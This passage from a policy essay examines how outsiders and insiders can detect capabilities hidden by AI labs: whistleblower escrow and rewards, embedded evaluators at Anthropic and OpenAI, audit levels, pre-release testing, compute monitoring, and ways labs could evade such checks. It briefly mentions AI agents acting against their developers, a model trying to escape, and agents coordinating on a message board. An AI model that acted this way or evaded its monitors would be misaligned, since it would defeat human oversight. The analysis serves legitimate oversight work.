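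Matching reports about AI could be difficult. Two reports labeled with "AI safety" and the same company's name might concern different things, and two people who had seen parts of the same problem might choose different labels. A lab could also tell a loyal employee to file a false report in the hope of meeting whoever had filed a real one. Psst's lawyers would have to question both people in a match before introducing them.

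Delay is a bigger problem for a dangerous model than for an old fraud, because a warning held for six months until a match may be useless. Ayres and Unkovic would let depositors withdraw from the escrow and complain alone at any time. For AI, whoever runs the escrow could also contact a depositor after a few weeks without a match and offer a confidential meeting with an expert. Where only the first person to report gets a reward, an employee waiting for a match could lose it to someone who reports sooner. Dating the employee's claim from the deposit would solve this.

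### Which rules need each other

Rewards and leniency work only if the lab can be penalized for breaking a duty, so without a duty to disclose, a reward would be worth nothing. If a lab with $5 billion in turnover faced a fine of 3 percent of that turnover, a one in ten chance of receiving 10 percent of the fine would have an expected value of $1.5 million, more than the engineer's total expected loss.

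Governments could start by protecting shares, banning silencing contracts and hiring experts, because these measures don't depend on a violation. They depend partly on each other. Protected shares and an anonymous channel cut the engineer's expected loss from $1 million to $170,000, but an engineer who thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that anyone will act still has too little reason to report. Expert staff can raise that chance only if their agency has the power to demand records or stop a test. An escrow needs the same experts to receive its reports, and its depositors need legal protection once it releases their reports.

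### The costs of encouraging reports

A report could contain instructions for an attack, and the risk is greatest when an employee goes to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect press disclosures only if official channels had failed or would be futile, or if the danger was imminent and serious. They would not protect the disclosure of classified information. Even supporters of whistleblowers find press disclosure a difficult issue, since Koch and Ganz, who co-wrote the proposal, have advised against it elsewhere.

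Reports to an agency carry a smaller risk, but a database of the labs' most dangerous secrets would attract spies. The agency could reduce that risk by first asking for a description of what the model did and the name of the test, then inspecting the details at the lab. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) also argues that well-designed protections can avoid exposing trade secrets.

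False alarms could overwhelm the agency even if most employees are honest. Suppose 50 of 1,000 reports describe a real danger and reviewers judge each report correctly 90 percent of the time. They would pass on 45 real dangers and 95 false alarms. If they could repeat the lab's test and were right 99 percent of the time, they would pass on about 50 real dangers and 10 false alarms. Beri and Baker say the number of false reports matters less than how often they lead to penalties, because a lab that expects punishment either way has less reason to obey the law. The 90-day presumption could also tempt an employee who expects to lose their job to file a weak report first.

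Reporting rules might make people inside labs less candid. A tester who knows a regulator could read any memo may write "unexpected behaviour" instead of "the model tried to escape", or raise the matter only in conversation. Safety work would suffer, because colleagues need frank accounts of what went wrong. To limit this, the law should penalise a lab for failing to disclose a danger, but never for finding or recording one. Escrow might also help, because a single misunderstanding would be less likely to reach the authorities.

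Managers' most predictable response is to tell fewer people. Jones (2025) reports in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that technology companies were already dividing up information so that no one employee could see the whole problem. Cutting the number who know from 60 to 20 would roughly cancel out the effect of a law that tripled each person's chance of reporting. Telling fewer people would weaken escrow most, since it needs at least two people who know the same thing.

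A disclosure law could limit this by requiring labs to show dangerous test results to a minimum group, such as the whole safety team, an outside assessor and the officers who sign the certificate. The lab would also keep a list of everyone with access. But the lab could lie about who belonged on it, and an employee who had never seen the result wouldn't know there was anything to report.

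## Finding hidden capabilities without relying on insiders

Outsiders can also look for hidden capabilities themselves, without waiting for anyone inside a lab to come forward.

| Method | What outsiders can see | When they can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Records, models and staff, as far as a contract or law allows | At set times or after a major change |
| Embedded evaluators | Much the same, while the work is going on | For as long as their access lasts |
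| Government testing before release | What a nearly finished model can do | Once the lab plans a release |
| Subpoena | Documents and messages that already exist | Once an authority suspects something |
| Monitoring of computing clusters | That a large training run took place | During or after the run |
| Victims and independent researchers | Effects outside the lab | After a model has acted |

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, staff-like access to a lab. Anthropic and OpenAI both announced such arrangements in autumn 2026, on quite different terms.

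### METR inside Anthropic

In September, Dario Amodei promised access to outside evaluators and compared them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. The evaluators would check that Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR had started to get this access.

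Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment and can use its internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto what METR publishes. The company's other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, have less access and more limited rights to publish.

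METR had already been working at Anthropic since August 12, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff there for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

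Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the study, the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, though they can't check the conclusion.

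METR also read a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In the public one, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private one, it put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, but that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators.

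The public statement was arguably accurate, but it left out how close the company thought it was to the line. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement without a leak, though only because Anthropic had chosen to show METR the private report.

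### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman had promised to match Amodei's commitment. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Each assessor has an agreed scope, and METR's covers reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results.

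| Assessor | Subject | Access | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Six people for four months | Two reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model from that run, transcripts and monitoring records | Findings, subject to OpenAI's general terms |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal-only | A report on released models only |
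| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, studied with Goodfire's tools | Some findings as the work proceeds |

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms that let METR set its own priorities, but only within the selected run. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like contract work.

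The terms for Apollo are better in some ways. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but it can't ask for redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that Apollo may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

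Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out its terms in the most detail. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It isn't allowed to publish results about internal-only models, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get its complete, unredacted findings. The board would therefore learn of any dangerous capability Transluce found in such a model, but Transluce couldn't tell the public. The published terms don't name a regulator as a recipient of the findings.

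Transluce itself says this isn't comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

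A request to delay publication can be reasonable if a report describes a flaw that attackers could use. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that in September OpenAI included time to fix findings before publication in its principles for outside assessment. A fixed limit, like the one Anthropic's researchers set for publishing software flaws, would keep such a delay from becoming indefinite.

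### What a full audit would require

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence different audits can provide.

| Level | How far auditors depend on the company | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Heavily, and they mostly assess particular systems | Best current practice, recommended for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | Less, with more non-public information and a view of the whole company | Near-term goal for the leading labs |
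| AAL-3 | Less again, with fewer assumptions taken on trust | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | So little that they can rule out significant deception | Not yet feasible |

Auditors would get more access at higher levels, which could include the insides of models, training processes, records of decisions, staff interviews and data on how the company divides its computing power between projects. They would choose their own measures instead of just checking the company's. Their conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, because a new model could make a report out of date within days. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would get the unredacted report.

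METR's study of Anthropic has some features of AAL-2, since it drew on interviews and data from across the company. Transluce's pilot is probably closer to AAL-1. Neither could rule out that a lab had withheld a document or a model from the evaluators, which is the possibility that matters most for concealment.

### Tests before release

Governments have tested some models before release because labs let them. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with the American and British AI safety institutes and with private testers. Outside assessors received early versions of its o3 model and the versions it was considering for launch.

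In September 2026, Senate negotiators considered making cooperation compulsory. Their draft would have let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe and let the company challenge that decision in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the main dispute was over who should run the tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted to require developers to work with government experts. The talks stalled later that month.

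Instead, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on September 29. According to Lau and colleagues, participating companies promised internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. OpenAI presents its four assessors as a way of keeping this promise, which is weaker than the one Altman made on September 12.

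California also passed two laws that month setting up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors. Certification can help a regulator decide whom to trust, but evaluators still need a right to enter the lab.

Any rule that gives the government time to test a model before release has a gap, because the lab decides when, or whether, to release it. A better rule would let the government test a model once the lab starts using it internally. For Mythos Preview, this would have guaranteed officials a chance to test the model six weeks before outside partners had it.

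### Subpoenas and computing power

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over evidence, so it doesn't depend on the lab's goodwill. But an authority has to know roughly what to ask for, and a lab can contest the order or answer it narrowly, as California accuses OpenAI of doing. A subpoena for documents also can't produce results from tests that nobody ran.

Large training runs are harder to hide than documents. A training run using 40 percent of the capacity of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, would take about 29 days to reach 10^26 operations, California's threshold for a frontier model. A cloud provider would know that one customer had used that many chips for a month, and an electricity supplier would probably notice the demand.

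In its comment on the US government's AI action plan, METR suggested preparing rules that would require labs to report training runs and deployments above some scale. A regulator could then compare each lab's reported runs with the models the lab had disclosed, and ask about any run with no matching model.

Computing records show that a model probably exists, but not what it can do. A busy cluster might be serving customers or running many small experiments rather than training a new model. A lab could also give an old model a dangerous ability by training it relatively little more or connecting it to better tools, and the records might show nothing unusual.

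### A capability the lab prefers not to measure

The hardest case for all these methods is a model that a lab uses only internally, does not plan to release, and has deliberately not tested for a dangerous ability. There is no victim and no incriminating document. Nobody outside the lab can get hold of the model, whereas regulators could test Volkswagen's cars on the road. Even an honest audit of the lab's claims might find nothing wrong, because the lab has made no claim about the ability.

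A disclosure law could make this worse. METR has acknowledged that requiring disclosure might give developers a reason to avoid discovering risks, according to PulseAugur's *METR proposes greater transparency in frontier AI model development and risks*. The obvious remedy is to have someone other than the developer run the tests.

In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write out before answering. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* used this access to assess whether AI agents inside the labs might act against their developers' wishes. So outsiders can examine a model before its release without obvious serious harm to the lab. But the assessment covered only one month, so it would miss a stronger model that a lab finished the week after.

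Evaluators also need enough time and computing power. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1 percent of attempts, evaluators have only a 39 percent chance of seeing it succeed in 50 attempts, but a 99 percent chance in 500. A lab that wanted a reassuring result could stop early or give the model poor tools. Evaluators can avoid this only if they decide how many attempts to make and how to set the model up.

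The four projects at OpenAI concentrate on safeguards and on alignment, meaning whether models behave as their developers intend. None is mainly a search for dangerous abilities, such as designing a biological weapon, though an assessor might come across such an ability during the work. A lab could therefore cooperate fully with all four and still never learn what its best model could do in a biology laboratory. To close this gap, evaluators would need a legal right to run tests of their choice on any model above a certain scale, including internal models.

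### Consent, staff and security

The most common criticism of embedded evaluators is that the lab can send them away. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too little independence. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the rules for accountants would disqualify many METR staff.

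METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic, and its disagreement with the company over the early warning threshold suggests that its staff can contradict their hosts. The public would also notice if a lab expelled its evaluators. These points ease doubts about the evaluators' independence more than doubts about their authority. A lab under pressure might prefer brief bad publicity to an inspection, and only a law could force it to accept one.

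The staff shortage is at least as serious. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic amounted to about half a year of one person's work. In *The situation we are in*, Haggstrom quotes an evaluator who describes METR and other independent groups as "woefully under-resourced" and struggling to build tests fast enough. Money and training would help, but new assessors would have to come from the same small pool of experts that the labs hire from.

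Hiring more staff wouldn't settle what they should measure. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is too early to talk of auditing the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it and companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. She wants the evidence to be more public so that others can develop standards. Her objection is weaker for hacking, where a working exploit is fairly clear proof of the ability.

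Every outsider with access is also a possible route for spies. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole a key to its account for using public models in March. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security.

Evaluators can limit what a thief or a careless colleague could reveal. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about a non-public model, and they refer to it by a codename. Evaluators can also keep the most sensitive material on site by working at the lab and using its equipment, though this may let the lab see which files they open and whom they meet.

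### How inspectors and insiders help each other

Evaluators can check only a small part of what a lab does. Suppose a lab has hidden the result of one of its 400 tests, and evaluators have time to repeat 20. If they choose at random, they have a 5 percent chance of picking the hidden one. An employee can tell them which test to check without copying any documents, which would be risky on a monitored computer, because the evaluators can ask for the records or run the test again.

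Evaluators who work on site can also help employees report dangers. An employee who is unsure how serious a danger is can ask one of them, and a report is more likely to succeed if the person who receives it has access to the model and can verify the claim. This might be enough to persuade the engineer in the earlier example to speak up.

Routine interviews can hide who gave evaluators a piece of information. If evaluators talk to fifteen people, as METR did at Anthropic, and later ask about a particular test, the lab can't easily tell who mentioned it. This works only if the evaluators choose whom to interview and the lab doesn't sit in.

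OpenAI's rules for Apollo weaken this protection. NPR reports that if an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, but that request also alerts the company. Employees who aren't on the list therefore can't discuss a serious concern with the assessors in any depth without OpenAI knowing first. The rule protects trade secrets, but a lab could do that by holding assessors to strict confidentiality while still letting any employee talk to them in private.

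Such freedom might have helped before the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator who had talked to both the team that noticed the agents' message board and the leaders who could have stopped the tests could have made the connection.

Inspections can also lead people to confess, for the same reason that leniency works better when a cartel fears detection. A manager who expects evaluators to repeat a test next month gains less by hiding the result today. If the law also reduces the penalty for those who come forward first, the manager has a reason to disclose the result before the evaluators arrive.

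However, embedded evaluators could make some employees less likely to report. Employees who see METR staff in the office every day may assume that METR already knows about a problem. Evaluators can counter this by telling staff what they are and aren't examining. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argues that labs should publish their policies for disclosing dangerous capabilities and strengthen whistleblower protections, so that employees can reveal when a lab breaks those policies. For that to work alongside inspection, the law would have to protect employees who report to embedded evaluators, which California's SB 53 doesn't do.
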